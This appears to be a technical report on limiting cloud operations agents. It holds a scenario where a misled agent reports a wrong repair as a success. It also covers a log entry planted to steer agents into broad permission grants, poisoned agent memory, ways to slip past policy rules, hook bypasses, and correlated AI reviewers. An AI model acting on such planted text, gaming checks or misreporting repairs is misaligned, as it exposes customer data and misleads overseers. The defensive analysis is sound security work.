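| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Terraform could process every repaired file, so a company that checked only for that would have accepted them all. In one case, a virtual machine's disk was unencrypted. Sonnet removed the machine's public network address but left the disk unencrypted. Removing the address looks like a sensible security improvement, so a hurried reviewer could easily approve the change. Sonnet corrected the mistake on its second attempt, after Checkov's result came back.

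The results also varied by type of fault. These figures combine all three models:

| Type of fault in the Terraform files | Plain request | Up to three checked attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing encryption | 83% | 97% |
| Weak monitoring and logging | 56% | 83% |
| Excessive access | 46% | 71% |
| Weak network protection | 33% | 67% |
| Public exposure | 17% | 94% |

Missing encryption was the easiest to repair because the fix is often one added line. Excessive access is closer to the shop's problem, and the models failed on more than a quarter of those files even with the scanner's help. The groups are small, however: public exposure covers only six files, so the 17% represents three successes in 18 attempts.

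The low rates for single attempts probably exaggerate how badly the models would do in practice. The plain request did not specify which fault Chauhan had chosen, and many of the test files contained several deliberate faults, so a model could fail the test even if it usefully repaired a different one. Naming the fault in the structured request did not raise the Terraform scores, but Checkov still reported the fault if another resource in the same file had it, and the fixed answer format may itself have caused errors. Both Claude models succeeded every time on the simpler Kubernetes files. Newer models are now available.

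The checks can also miss problems. If a repair added another fault of a type already present, it would not count as introducing a new one. Checkov reads the file without running the system, so it cannot show whether the service still works after a repair. Sonnet's repair might have cut the machine off from its users and still left the disk unencrypted.

A reviewer can mistake a plausible but incorrect repair for a correct one. If a deployment agent changes the wrong setting and reports success, the management agent may mark the fault as fixed and stop looking for it. The shop's engineers would then believe the shop was safer than before when it was not.

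### The shop's request with no controls

Suppose no safeguard stops the management agent's original request from taking effect in the cloud account. The deployment agent finds the explanation reasonable and gives the order service access to all the shop's storage. Receipts start saving again within seconds, the alarm clears, and the management agent closes the incident.

The next morning, an engineer looks through the account's activity record, which shows that the deployment agent's role changed the permissions of the order service's role overnight. The deployment agent makes such changes regularly, and this one coincides with a fault that is now fixed. The entry does not show that access to the receipts alone would have been enough, or that the idea came from a log entry that a visitor may have written. If someone compared the account with the shop's infrastructure code, they might notice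 the difference.

Nobody has stolen anything yet. The order service still saves receipts and does not use its new access, so the extra permissions cause no errors that would prompt an engineer to remove them. But the service accepts text from the public, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to use its credentials. Before the change, that attacker could have reached only the receipts, but now they could also copy the customer records and, because the service needs to write files, overwrite the backups that the shop would need to recover.

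The attack on the order service might follow the same night if the visitor planted the log entry as part of a plan. If the management agent was only mistaken, the permissions might go unused for a year until an unrelated attacker found them. By then, the shop may have deleted the application log that held the recommendation, and its engineers would have little chance of finding out why the order service could read everything.

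## Limiting what each agent is permitted to do

The order service gained access to the customer records and backups because no permission setting in the shop's account blocked it. A persuasive message can sway the deployment agent's model, but it has no effect on the permission check that the cloud provider runs when the agent's call arrives. Permissions can therefore stop a harmful change even after an attacker has misled both agents, but engineers have to set them before knowing which repairs the agents will need to make.

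### How AWS decides whether to allow a call

AWS customers write permissions in policies, which are documents that list operations, the resources they apply to, and whether to allow or deny them. The account's root user has full access by default. For anyone else, AWS denies a call unless a policy explicitly allows it, and one explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides every policy that allows the call (AWS, 2025).

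For a role acting within its own account, the answer usually depends on four kinds of policy. The role's own policy grants permissions. A permissions boundary sets the most that the role's own policy can grant. Organisation policies set limits for whole accounts, some on the identities in the account and others on its resources. A session policy is a temporary limit that a program attaches when it assumes the role. The effective permissions E are:

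E = (I ∩ B ∩ O ∩ S) − D

I, B, O and S are the sets of operations allowed by the role's own policy, its boundary, the organisation's policies and the session policy, respectively. The symbol ∩ means that only operations in all four sets count. D contains everything that any of these policies explicitly denies. A limit that the shop has not set removes nothing.

Boundaries, organisation policies and session policies grant no permissions by themselves. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user named Shirley, whose boundary covers storage, monitoring and servers but whose own policy allows her only to create users. She can do nothing, because no action is allowed by both.

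Connecting an agent to another agent can only expand what it can reach, unlike adding a limiting policy to a role, which can only reduce what the role may do.

Suppose the shop applies all four kinds of policy to its deployment agent. The boundary does not allow the agent to reserve GPU machines, which it never needs to do. The organisation's policy forbids anyone to switch off the activity record. When a request comes from the management agent, the deployment agent's software assumes the role with a session policy that allows only restarts and changes to the order service's permissions.

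| Operation | Role's own policy | Boundary | Organisation's policy | Session policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the order service | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allow |
| Change the order service's permissions | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allow |
| Create a server | Allows | Allows | Allows | Omits | Deny |
| Reserve GPU machines | Allows | Omits | Allows | Omits | Deny |
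| Switch off the activity record | Allows | Allows | Denies | Omits | Deny |

An engineer could still ask the deployment agent for a new server, because the software would attach a more permissive session policy to an engineer's request. The software has to choose the policy based on the sender's verified identity. If the model chose it, a message that led the model to attempt a change could also lead it to choose a policy that allows that change.

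AWS would still allow the request to open all the storage, because the request changes the order service's permissions, and the shop wants its agents to be able to repair those at night.

### Limiting what the order service can receive

The engineers can also put a boundary on the order service's own role. If that boundary covers only the receipts storage, the deployment agent can write the broad grant into the role's policy, but most of the grant has no effect:

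{receipts, customer records, backups} ∩ {receipts} = {receipts}

The receipts start saving again and the customer records stay inaccessible, although both agents made the wrong decision. This boundary is probably the most useful permission setting in the shop's case because nobody has to recognise the request as harmful. However, the engineers have to know what each service needs, and someone has to change the boundary before the order service can take on a new task that uses other storage. A company with hundreds of services may be tempted to write broad boundaries to avoid this work.

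The deployment agent must also be unable to remove the boundary. In an AWS example, an administrator named María wants her colleague Zhang to create users for her. Her policies let him create them only if he attaches a boundary she wrote, and bar him from editing or removing it. When Zhang forgets the boundary on his first attempt, AWS rejects the call. The shop could set the same condition, so that the deployment agent can change only roles that carry an approved boundary.

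AWS points out that María's arrangement still lets Zhang create a user who can open storage that he cannot open himself. María is therefore in effect trusting him with that storage. For the same reason, the shop's engineers should count everything the approved boundaries allow as something the deployment agent could do. That is still much less than it could do with unrestricted power to change permissions.

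The formula also leaves out policies that customers attach to resources. A storage area, for example, can have its own policy listing who may use it, and within a single account AWS can accept this in place of a grant in the role's policy. If the storage policy names a role, the role's boundary and any session policy still apply. But if it names a particular session of that role, it can permit an operation even when the role's policy, the boundary and the session policy all omit it. An explicit denial still blocks the operation.

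AWS illustrates the difference with Nikhil, the user Zhang creates. Nikhil's boundary explicitly denies access to the storage for logs, so changing the storage's policy cannot give him access. The boundary omits the service that stores passwords and other secrets, so he can read a secret if someone attaches a policy to it that allows him to.

A deployment agent with permission to edit storage policies could therefore give the order service's current session access to the backups, despite the boundary. To prevent this, the shop's engineers should make the boundary explicitly deny access to the backups and customer records. They could also deny the deployment agent permission to edit those two storage policies.

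The formula has further exceptions. Calls between accounts follow separate rules, and the policies on encryption keys and on who may assume a role must themselves allow the caller. AWS lists nine types of policy, including some for network connections and shared resources. An engineer can use the formula to plan a role's permissions, but should test the important denials with real calls.

### How AWS DevOps Agent narrows each change

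AWS DevOps Agent investigates with a read-only role and makes approved changes with a separate action role. *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a ready-made AWS policy for the action role, allows every AWS operation on every resource, except the operations of nine services that deal with accounts, identities and credentials. It still allows eight operations from those services, mostly simple lookups such as listing the account's roles. Because the policy allows everything it doesn't exclude, it will also allow the operations of any service that AWS launches later.

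Under this policy, the action role could not make the change to the order service's role that the management agent requested. But the policy does allow changes to firewall rules, public access to storage, encryption and logging. A customer who looked only at this policy might conclude that the agent could weaken almost any security setting except identity permissions.

According to the AWS documentation that Takayama quotes, the agent never uses the role's full permissions. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy that covers only that operation and the resources involved. The policy can include only operations on a list that AWS maintains. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, each decision applies to one paused tool call, so approving one change does not approve the next.

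AWS also refuses some operations even if the role allows them and an operator approves. With R as the role's permissions, A as the approved operation on its resources, L as AWS's list of supported operations, and G as the operations it always refuses, the permissions for a single change are:

E = (R ∩ A ∩ L) − G

The operations forbidden to the agent include deleting resources, changing permissions boundaries, and passing a role to a machine or function. Operators who want to delete something must use their own credentials. The ban on changing boundaries keeps the agent from loosening its own limits, and the ban on passing roles would block a request for a small server with the backup system's role.

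In Takayama's trial, the agent refused the firewall repair because the operation was not on AWS's list, even though the ready-made policy allowed it. Customers therefore cannot tell what the agent can do by reading its role. This was one user's early test, and AWS may since have added the operation.

Later updates concern how customers set up the feature. On 14 October 2026 AWS published a template for creating the action role, to stop directed actions from failing when the agent requested its credentials. The template includes conditions that guard against the confused deputy problem. AWS's *Document history*, which runs to 11 November, lists no change to the operations the agent refuses.

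AWS's activity record for the account lists the operator who approved each action. This would partly fill the gap in the shop's record, but it identifies only the approver, who may have followed a diagnosis that came from a planted log entry.

### Limits on what the agent reads

AWS has limited the agent's investigations with a session policy since at least May 2026, when it added this guardrail to the documentation. In *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, Takayama (2026) gave the agent AWS's AdministratorAccess policy, which allows nearly everything, and asked it to query the activity record. The query scanned about 6.25 GB of data but failed because the agent could not save the results to storage. The guardrail probably blocked the save, since saving a file to storage was not among the extra permissions that AWS supported.

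The limit protects customers who grant too much access by mistake, but AWS decides what it covers. The standard policy for investigations went through nine versions between 26 March and 2 July 2026, and Takayama found that the last two only added permissions. Customers could also choose to let the agent read individual database records, stored files and the parameters that applications use. On 5 August, AWS extended this choice to every operation in its general read-only policy. A company that reviewed the agent's access in April would have to review it again.

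Wider read access also gives outsiders more places to plant text. AWS says customers can limit the agent by service, region, resource name or tag, but warns that an agent with too little access may miss causes in the supporting infrastructure. In the shop, a management agent that couldn't read the storage permissions would have struggled to explain why the receipts stopped saving.

### Azure SRE Agent and borrowed permissions

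Customers choose between two permission levels when they create an Azure SRE Agent. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, at both levels the agent uses a managed identity that Azure creates with it. At the Reader level, this identity can view settings, logs and measurements in the resource groups (sets of Azure resources managed together) that the customer selects. At the Privileged level, it can also modify resources of the types that Azure finds in those groups.

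Even a Reader agent can make some changes. At both levels, Microsoft gives the agent a role that lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings across the whole subscription, which may contain many resource groups. The agent needs this role to handle alerts. But a Reader agent misled by a planted log entry might use it to close a genuine alert or weaken the monitoring that would reveal an attack, without borrowing anyone's permissions.

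When the managed identity lacks permission for a change, the agent can ask to use a person's permissions instead, which Microsoft calls on-behalf-of access. For example, if Azure refuses a Reader agent's attempt to add capacity to an application, the agent explains the refusal and shows a "Grant permissions" button. If an administrator of the agent agrees, the agent runs the command again with the administrator's credentials. Ordinary users of the agent cannot authorise this, nor can anyone with a personal Microsoft account.

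A Reader agent may at times be able to do more than a Privileged one, because an administrator can agree to lend it permissions. The Privileged agent's own identity can modify only certain types of resources in selected groups, while the administrator may control the entire subscription, including other people's access to it. A company that chose the Reader level as the safer option should also check what permissions its administrators have.

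How long the agent can use an administrator's permission also matters. Microsoft stores the token (the digital credential that represents this permission) in encrypted form with the record of the approval. In a deep investigation, the agent reuses the token for every operation in that task but cannot use it for other tasks. When the investigation ends, the agent returns to its managed identity.

An administrator may agree to let an agent use their permissions because one service needs a restart, but the agent may then read more logs and run further commands as it investigates. Text planted in one of those logs could influence a later operation that uses the administrator's permissions. Requiring approval for each change would reduce this risk, but the administrator's token would still allow more than the session policy that AWS creates for a single operation.

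| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity that makes a change | The action role | The managed identity, or an administrator's identity |
| Highest possible permissions | The action role, minus unsupported and refused operations | The managed identity's roles, or the administrator's permissions |
| How long extra permissions last | One approved operation | In a deep investigation, until the task ends |
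| What happens if permissions are missing | The change fails | The agent can ask to borrow an administrator's permissions |

The AWS design is safer if an agent is misled, because each approval adds very little to what the agent can do. Azure's design is more flexible, because an administrator can help the agent with a fault that nobody anticipated. Takayama's firewall repair shows the flexibility that AWS customers give up.

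Google Cloud has its own versions of these limits. An agent can temporarily act as a service account through impersonation. Lilly Tech Systems' tutorial *least privilege for agents* shows how to create a service account for deployments to a test environment and give an agent a token that expires after an hour. Google Cloud also has deny policies, which override grants, and principal access boundaries, which limit the resources an identity can reach. For Google's storage service, a customer can narrow a token further with a Credential Access Boundary, much as a session policy narrows a role on AWS.

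Making a token expire after an hour helps if someone steals it and tries to use it the next day. It would not have helped the shop, because the deployment agent needs only seconds to change a permission, and the new permission remains after the token expires.

### A default role that connected every agent

Engineers often accept the permissions that a setup tool creates, especially in an early trial. Unit 42 examined a starter toolkit for AWS's Bedrock AgentCore that uses one command to set up an agent, storage for its memories and software, and a role that defines its permissions. The researchers found that the role covered resources throughout the AWS account instead of only the new agent's.

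| Permission in the default role | What an attacker who controlled one agent could do |
|---|---|
| Use the memory of any agent | Read users' conversations or plant false memories |
| Download any software image in the account | Read the code and settings of other agents |
| Run code in any code interpreter | Use permissions that belong to the interpreter |
| Start any agent | Give work to an agent with more permissions |

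An attacker needed a memory store's identifier to use it. Unit 42 found one of these identifiers in another agent's software image, which the default role allowed every agent to download. Two permissions that were each too broad therefore combined to expose the memory.

The code interpreters created a problem similar to role passing. Each interpreter runs programs under its own role, so an agent that may use every interpreter can also use the permissions of all those roles. An auditor would have to examine them as well as the agent's own role.

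If the shop had built its agents with this toolkit, the management agent could have started the deployment agent directly, even if the engineers had never planned to connect the two. It could also have falsely recorded in the deployment agent's memory that the engineers had approved wider storage access. Checking signatures on the messages between the two agents would not have revealed this, because the false record would not have arrived in a message.

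Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied that the default roles provide "a flat permission structure" that conflicts with least privilege, and that nobody should use them in production. It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

The warning helps only people who read it before they deploy. A trial can easily become the production system with the role unchanged, because the agent works just as well with excessive permissions. Unit 42 reports that AWS changed the documentation, but does not mention a change to the default roles. A customer can fix the problem by giving each agent its own role, which names only that agent's memory, software image and interpreters.

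### Acting with the requester's permissions

Even with a narrow role, a deployment agent that uses its own permissions for every request can end up doing things the requester isn't permitted to do. This is known as the confused deputy problem. The system can instead pass the requester's identity along with the request and allow only what the requester is permitted to do. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to online services, supports this through token exchange.

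Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a service. The agent sends an authorisation server a token that represents the engineer, often with a second token that identifies the agent. The server checks whether this agent may act for this engineer. If so, it issues a new token for the service the agent needs to call, and can give that token fewer permissions than the engineer's token. Microsoft's on-behalf-of access is broadly similar.

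The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) distinguishes between impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the service that receives the new token sees only the engineer, whereas with delegation it sees that the agent is acting for the engineer. Delegation is preferable for an agent because the activity record can then show both the engineer and the agent.

A delegated token can also list earlier agents in the chain, which would preserve the origin of a request that the shop's deployment agent forwards to the access agent. However, under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the person and the current agent. Engineers could later find the management agent's name in the record, but its presence would not block the request.

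If the deployment agent acts for the management agent, the permissions for the request are those that both agents have:

P(request) = P(deployment agent) ∩ P(management agent)

The management agent has only read permissions, so the result contains no changes, not even the narrow repair. Giving the management agent more permissions would solve this but also remove the reason for having two agents.

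The authority to make a change therefore has to come from somewhere else, most obviously a person. If an engineer started the investigation, the deployment agent could use only the permissions they both have. This would not have limited the shop's request, because the shop's engineers can change any role in the account and so have all the permissions needed to open the storage.

An engineer's token also does not prove that the engineer wants a particular change. An engineer who asks an agent why receipts are missing has requested an explanation, and perhaps a repair, but not access to every storage area. If the agent keeps the token while it reads logs, text written by a stranger in those logs can influence what the agent does in the engineer's name.

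The deployment agent can instead receive permission for each approved change, limited to the operation and resources in that change. It would then not need standing permission to change every role in the account. AWS DevOps Agent limits permissions this way with its session policies. This approach is close to the capabilities that Hardy preferred.

For this to work, ordinary software has to turn the approved change into a session policy. If the deployment agent's model writes the policy from its own reading of the request, it can make the same mistake in the policy and the deployment. The software also has to prevent the agent from assuming its full role in another session, since a session policy limits only the session it applies to.

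Waiting for approval would leave the shop's receipts unsaved until morning, so the engineers might approve a few repairs in advance. One repair could restore only the order service's access to the receipts. The deployment agent would have a narrow role for each repair, and the management agent could request any of these repairs at any time. A request for broader access would have to wait for an engineer. This works well for common faults, but the engineers cannot write a repair for a fault they have not foreseen.

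### Proper and improper uses of the same permission

Least privilege works best when harmful changes need permissions that legitimate work does not. The deployment agent never needs to switch off the activity record, so the shop can deny that operation without disrupting the agent's work. The engineers can also set a boundary on the order service's role that allows the narrow storage repair but blocks the broad one, because the two involve different storage areas.

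Often a company cannot separate the permissions an agent needs from those it could misuse. A deployment agent that prepares the shop for a busy sales week needs permission to create servers, which also lets it create servers for cryptocurrency mining. A quota can limit how many it starts, but the control plane cannot distinguish programs that will serve customers from those that will not. An agent permitted to restart the order service to repair a fault can also restart it every five minutes, and each call will be equally valid.

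The permission limits would also have allowed the two changes that together exposed the shop's delivery lists. Denying permission for either change would have prevented the leak but blocked a task the shop wanted done.

A session policy that permits only one operation can still allow a harmful change. Takayama's agent needed to add a route to a network's routing table. A route to the correct gateway restores the connection, while a route to the wrong destination may cut the service off or send its traffic somewhere it should not go. Both changes use the same operation on the same table, so a policy limited to that operation and table allows either. A person or program has to check the destination in the proposed route to tell them apart.

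## Automatic rules on what a change may contain

A policy check is an automatic rule that accepts or rejects a proposed change according to its content. It can test the destination of a proposed route before the change takes effect.

Firewall changes need the same kind of check. The shop's deployment agent needs permission to edit firewall rules because a new service usually needs a new opening, but no legitimate edit would expose the customer database to the whole internet. Removing the permission would block legitimate edits along with dangerous ones. A policy check can instead reject any edit that lets outside addresses connect to a database and accept the rest. Like a permission limit, the check blocks a forbidden edit however persuasive the explanation for it is.

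### One rule and two versions of a change

The management agent's request to widen the order service's access suits this kind of rule. A permissions boundary on the service's role would already stop the broad grant, but engineers have to write a boundary for every service. If the shop labels each storage area by what it holds, one rule can cover all of its services:

```
for each storage permission that the change adds to a role:
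    if the role belongs to a service that takes input from the public:
        for each storage area that the permission covers:
            if the area's label is "customer data", "backup" or missing:
                reject the change, naming the role and the area
accept the change
```

The broad version of the change gives the order service all the shop's storage. The narrow version gives it only the receipts.

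| Storage area | Label | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | receipts | Covered, passes | Covered, passes |
| Product photographs | public | Covered, passes | Not covered |
| Customer records | customer data | Covered, fails | Not covered |
| Backups | backup | Covered, fails | Not covered |
| Result | | Rejected | Accepted |

The results would be the same whether the management agent was compromised, mistaken or pursuing an aim of its own.

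Because the rejection names the storage area, an honest deployment agent can propose the narrower change instead. An attacker who controls the management agent can use the same information to look for a harmful change that the rule does not cover.

One such change is a nightly job that copies the customer records into the receipts area, supposedly so that support staff can look up an address. The job takes no input from the public and the order service gains no permission, so the rule accepts the change. Once the job has run, the order service can read the customer records, much as it could have under the broad grant. The shop could add a rule against copying data between areas with different labels, but someone would have to think of it beforehand.

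The labels are another weak point. If the deployment agent relabels the customer records as "receipts", the rule will later let the order service read them. The shop therefore has to protect its labels as carefully as the rule itself.

### Where the shop can run the rule

Suppose the deployment agent proposes the broad grant as an edit to the shop's infrastructure code. The shop can test the change in the code, in Terraform's plan, at the control plane or in the live account.

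A scanner such as Checkov, which Chauhan used to test repairs, reads the code before anyone merges it, so the author gets an answer before anything in the cloud changes. But the edit may contain only the words "all storage", and the labels may be in another team's files. The scanner then cannot check the areas one by one, so the shop would have to reject every use of "all storage".

Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that tests structured data against written rules. It can check Terraform's plan, which lists the actions Terraform is about to take, and stop the pipeline if the plan breaks a rule. The plan includes effects that a reader of the code could easily miss, such as destroying and rebuilding a machine.

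Some values are still missing from the plan. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) points out that Terraform marks certain fields "known after apply" because their values exist only once the change has been made. A rule that ignores these fields leaves their values unchecked, but one that rejects them all will block many ordinary changes. The pipeline also has to apply the same plan it tested, because a plan generated again ten minutes later may be different.

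The provider applies rules at the control plane when a request arrives. Azure Policy can deny a request that would create or change a resource in a way the customer has forbidden. Google Cloud organisation policies can forbid public addresses on Google's managed databases. These rules apply whether the request comes from Terraform, a web portal or an agent.

AWS's CloudFormation Hooks also run before a change, but they mainly cover changes that go through CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code service. If the shop's deployment agent calls the storage service directly, no hook runs. The shop's rule may also be hard to express in a hook, because a single request to change a role does not include the labels on the storage areas.

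A service such as AWS Config can check the settings of the live account. This catches bad settings from any source, but only after they take effect. If the shop runs the check once a day, a bad permission will go undetected for 12 hours on average, and for up to 24.

### Changes that never reach the pipeline

When the deployment agent accepted the original request, it called the control plane directly without editing any code, so a rule in the pipeline would not have run.

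Engineers often make direct changes too. Yang, Guan and colleagues learned from interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers do this to fix incidents quickly, try out performance settings and turn on extra logging while looking for a fault. A company that relies on pipeline checks is therefore least protected during incidents, when its agents are busiest.

The shop can close this gap by allowing only the pipeline's role to change permissions and firewalls. The deployment agent would then have to propose an edit and wait for the pipeline, which would slow down repairs at night. If the agent has to keep making direct calls, the control plane should enforce the rule.

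Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a collection of product posts, also describes a condition in AWS permission policies that distinguishes requests sent through AWS's MCP server from direct calls. The shop could use this condition to block agents from changing permissions through that server while still letting the pipeline change them. An agent with credentials for direct calls could bypass the block.

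### Keeping the rules away from the agents

If the shop keeps its rules in the same repository as its infrastructure code, the deployment agent can propose a single edit that widens a permission and weakens the rule against it. The pipeline may then test the new permission against the weakened rule. The shop should keep its rules in a repository that the agents cannot write to, and deny the agents' roles permission to change control plane rules or grant exemptions from them.

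Written instructions to an agent are a poor place to set such limits. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports a study of 10,008 public GitHub repositories, which found 6,145 files that configure coding agents. About a tenth were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and most of the matching pairs were in different organisations. Fewer than 1% set any permission limits, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows. Madatha calls this comparison fragile because it rests on only 31 confirmed cases. The files are for coding agents rather than cloud agents, but a company that copies a stranger's instructions into its deployment agent takes a similar risk.

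### Rules on tool calls

Because separate software carries out a model's tool calls, a company can test each call before it takes effect.

AWS offers this as Policy in AgentCore, which has been generally available since 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that no rule allows. Customers write the rules in Cedar, a language AWS developed for permissions, and a rule can check a call's inputs as well as the tool's name.

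AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user named John may use a refund tool, and only for amounts of $500 or less. The rule beneath this description allows only amounts below $500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless, but a similar one in a firewall rule might cause harm.

The shop could give its deployment agent a tool that takes the names of a service and a storage area, with a rule that lets the order service access only the receipts. This would work much better than a tool that accepts any command, because the rule would check two clear values instead of a line of free text.

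The gateway covers only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that also holds ordinary cloud credentials can bypass it. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier calls. This makes the rules fast and lets AWS analyse them mathematically, but a rule that judges each call separately could accept both changes that together exposed the shop's delivery lists.

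The analysis is useful when someone edits a rule. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products. An engineer adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The longer rule looks stricter, but it accepts an order for 73 limited-edition units that the original blocked. AWS's program compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive. It can also find rules that contradict each other or allow everything. It cannot check whether a consistent rule is the one the customer meant to write.

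Azure SRE Agent has tool policies and hooks. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* explains that an administrator can allow a tool, deny it or require approval for it. For tools that run commands, a policy can also match the text of the command. Ordinary users cannot undo an administrator's denial, but they can allow a tool for one conversation, which skips an approval that the administrator required. In autonomous mode, the software approves these calls automatically, so only a denial stops them.

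Hooks are scripts or model prompts that run at set moments, such as before or after a tool call. A script that runs before the call receives the proposed command and can reject it, so an administrator could use one to enforce a rule like the shop's storage rule. But Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes several ways a hook can fail to protect anything.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The hook crashes | The call goes ahead, unless an administrator has changed the default |
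| The hook runs after the tool | It can withhold the result but cannot undo the change |
| A hook meant to run before calls names no tools | It never runs |
| The agent starts a child agent | Hooks set only on the parent do not run inside the child |
| A script returns "allow" | The call skips the tool policies, even an administrator's denial |
| An earlier hook asks for approval | Later hooks do not run |

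Microsoft has changed its advice on hooks. In a demonstration published in March 2026, it tried to block dangerous commands with a hook that runs after the tool. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that such a hook cannot stop a command from deleting files, because the command has already finished. It also says that its sample list of forbidden commands is not a security boundary, since an agent can write the same command in another way. It recommends tool policies and approval settings for limits that must be enforced.

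Azure SRE Agent became generally available in March 2026, according to *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release* (dchelupati, 2026). Microsoft's documentation gives no separate release status for hooks or tool policies. At its Ignite 2026 conference, Microsoft announced public previews of connectors that let the agent work in AWS and Google Cloud. All of a customer's AWS connections share one set of approval settings, so an administrator who relaxes approvals for a test account also relaxes them for production.

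### A second model as reviewer

A fixed rule catches only problems its author foresaw. A language model reviewing a change might flag that the order service needs one storage area but is about to receive all of them, even if nobody has written a rule about storage. It might also flag the nightly copy of customer records.

AWS DevOps Agent has a preview feature for reviewing code changes, which AWS calls release readiness review. Customers write their standards in plain English. The agent examines each code change for risks to other services, compares changes in access with AWS's recommended practices, and runs the software in an isolated environment. It then recommends blocking the change, proceeding with caution or releasing it, and posts its findings on the pull request. AWS's announcement gives no figures for how many harmful changes the review catches.

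A reviewer adds less protection if the text that misled the deployment agent can also mislead the reviewer. The chance that a harmful change gets past both is:

P(both accept) = P(deployment agent accepts) × P(reviewer accepts, given that the deployment agent did)

If each model accepts 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. But if the reviewer reads the same explanation and accepts 80% of the changes that misled the deployment agent, the figure rises to 8%, and the reviewer stops only a fifth of the harmful changes that the deployment agent accepted. The danger is greater if the same product writes the diagnosis and reviews the repair, since it may look for evidence in the same log both times.

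In its case for Cedar, AWS advises customers to treat the language model as untrusted. Madatha goes further and argues that one unpredictable component cannot be a trustworthy control on another. Madatha is right that AI review cannot provide a guarantee, because nobody can say in advance which harmful changes the reviewer will catch. But it doesn't follow that AI review is useless, since a reviewer that catches half of the harmful changes still halves the damage.

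The shop can make the two models' mistakes less alike by showing the reviewer the proposed change and the current settings but not the management agent's explanation. Without that explanation, the reviewer may reject some good repairs. It should only be able to block changes, so that a misled reviewer cannot overrule a fixed rule.

### Finding changes after the fact

If a harmful change gets through as a direct call, it produces drift, which the shop can look for by comparing the account with its infrastructure code. Terraform does part of this comparison whenever it works out a plan. It can detect changes to resources it already manages, but Yang, Guan and colleagues note that it cannot discover resources created without it. A cryptocurrency-mining server created by a direct call would therefore not appear in the plan. Some commercial tools scan the whole account for such resources, but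 scanning takes a great many calls to the provider and delays detection.

Researchers have also tried language models for this job, but an agent may trust a tool that has stopped working and take an empty log as proof that nothing is wrong. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests each property of the infrastructure in more than one way. A verifier agent picks a property from the specification, such as whether a machine is reachable. A second agent writes and runs a command to test it, then records the result. The verifier may draw a conclusion only after a set number of different commands have tested the same property. The researchers reason that two different commands are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

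The researchers compared RIVA with ReAct, a common design in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Both used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. To imitate a fault, the researchers made one tool return empty text. The table shows the share of tasks each design completed correctly.

| Design | All tools working | Log tool returns nothing | Measurement tool returns nothing |
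|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one test per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tests | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tests | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a broken tool, RIVA averaged 50.0% when it required two tests, compared with 27.3% for ReAct. Requiring three made RIVA useless, because the test environment lacked three different ways to check the same property and the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps. With two tests, RIVA did better with a broken tool than with working ones. ReAct also improved on some tasks when its log tool returned nothing, which the researchers attribute to the agent concentrating on the shorter and clearer measurements. The same explanation may apply to RIVA, or the difference may be chance, since the researchers ran each task only five times.

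These results are weak evidence that RIVA would find an unauthorised change. The tasks came from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for detecting and diagnosing incidents, and the agents did not compare an account with its infrastructure code. The broken tools returned nothing, whereas an attacker would supply a false answer. If an attacker planted an entry in a log, two different commands that read that log would both return it, and their agreement would make it more convincing. Ordinary software can compare some settings exactly, such as a role's permissions, and the shop has little reason to check those with a model that fails half the time.

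### Turning an unauthorised change into code

Once a company finds drift, it can change either the account or the code so that the two match. Terraform normally changes the account, so its next run would remove the order service's extra access if the deployment agent had edited a policy that Terraform manages. It would also undo an emergency repair that an engineer had made by hand.

Yang, Guan and colleagues built NSYNC to avoid losing such repairs. It copies changes made directly in the cloud account into the Terraform code. NSYNC reads the provider's activity record, discards calls that only retrieved information, and uses a language model to label the rest as creating, updating, deleting, attaching or detaching a resource. It then drops changes that cancelled each other out and has an agent edit the Terraform files until they match the account.

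In tests on 372 cases of drift in five real Terraform projects, NSYNC produced a correct edit on the first attempt 80% of the time, compared with 49% for an ordinary agent running on Claude. With three attempts, the figures were 97% and 71%.

An edit counted as correct if the code matched the live infrastructure, so a system that accurately copied an attacker's change into the code would get full marks. The cases were mostly routine tasks from AWS's own operating guides. The researchers acknowledge that they assume every change NSYNC detects belongs in the code, and they leave separating wanted from unwanted changes to future work. They also treat account information about users as noise, although the caller's identity is one of the few clues to whether a change was authorised.

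In the shop, NSYNC would find the order service's new access the next morning and propose an edit to record it. The edit would accurately describe the account and look like routine maintenance. If someone merged it, the drift would disappear, and so would the best remaining sign that anything was wrong. If an engineer later removed the broad access by hand, Terraform would restore it on the next run.

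A change that someone makes and then reverses leaves no drift between the account and the code. If an attacker opened access to the backups for ten minutes, copied them and closed access again, the account would still match the code, and only the activity record would contain evidence of the attack. NSYNC deliberately discards a change and its reversal because together they do not affect what the code should contain.

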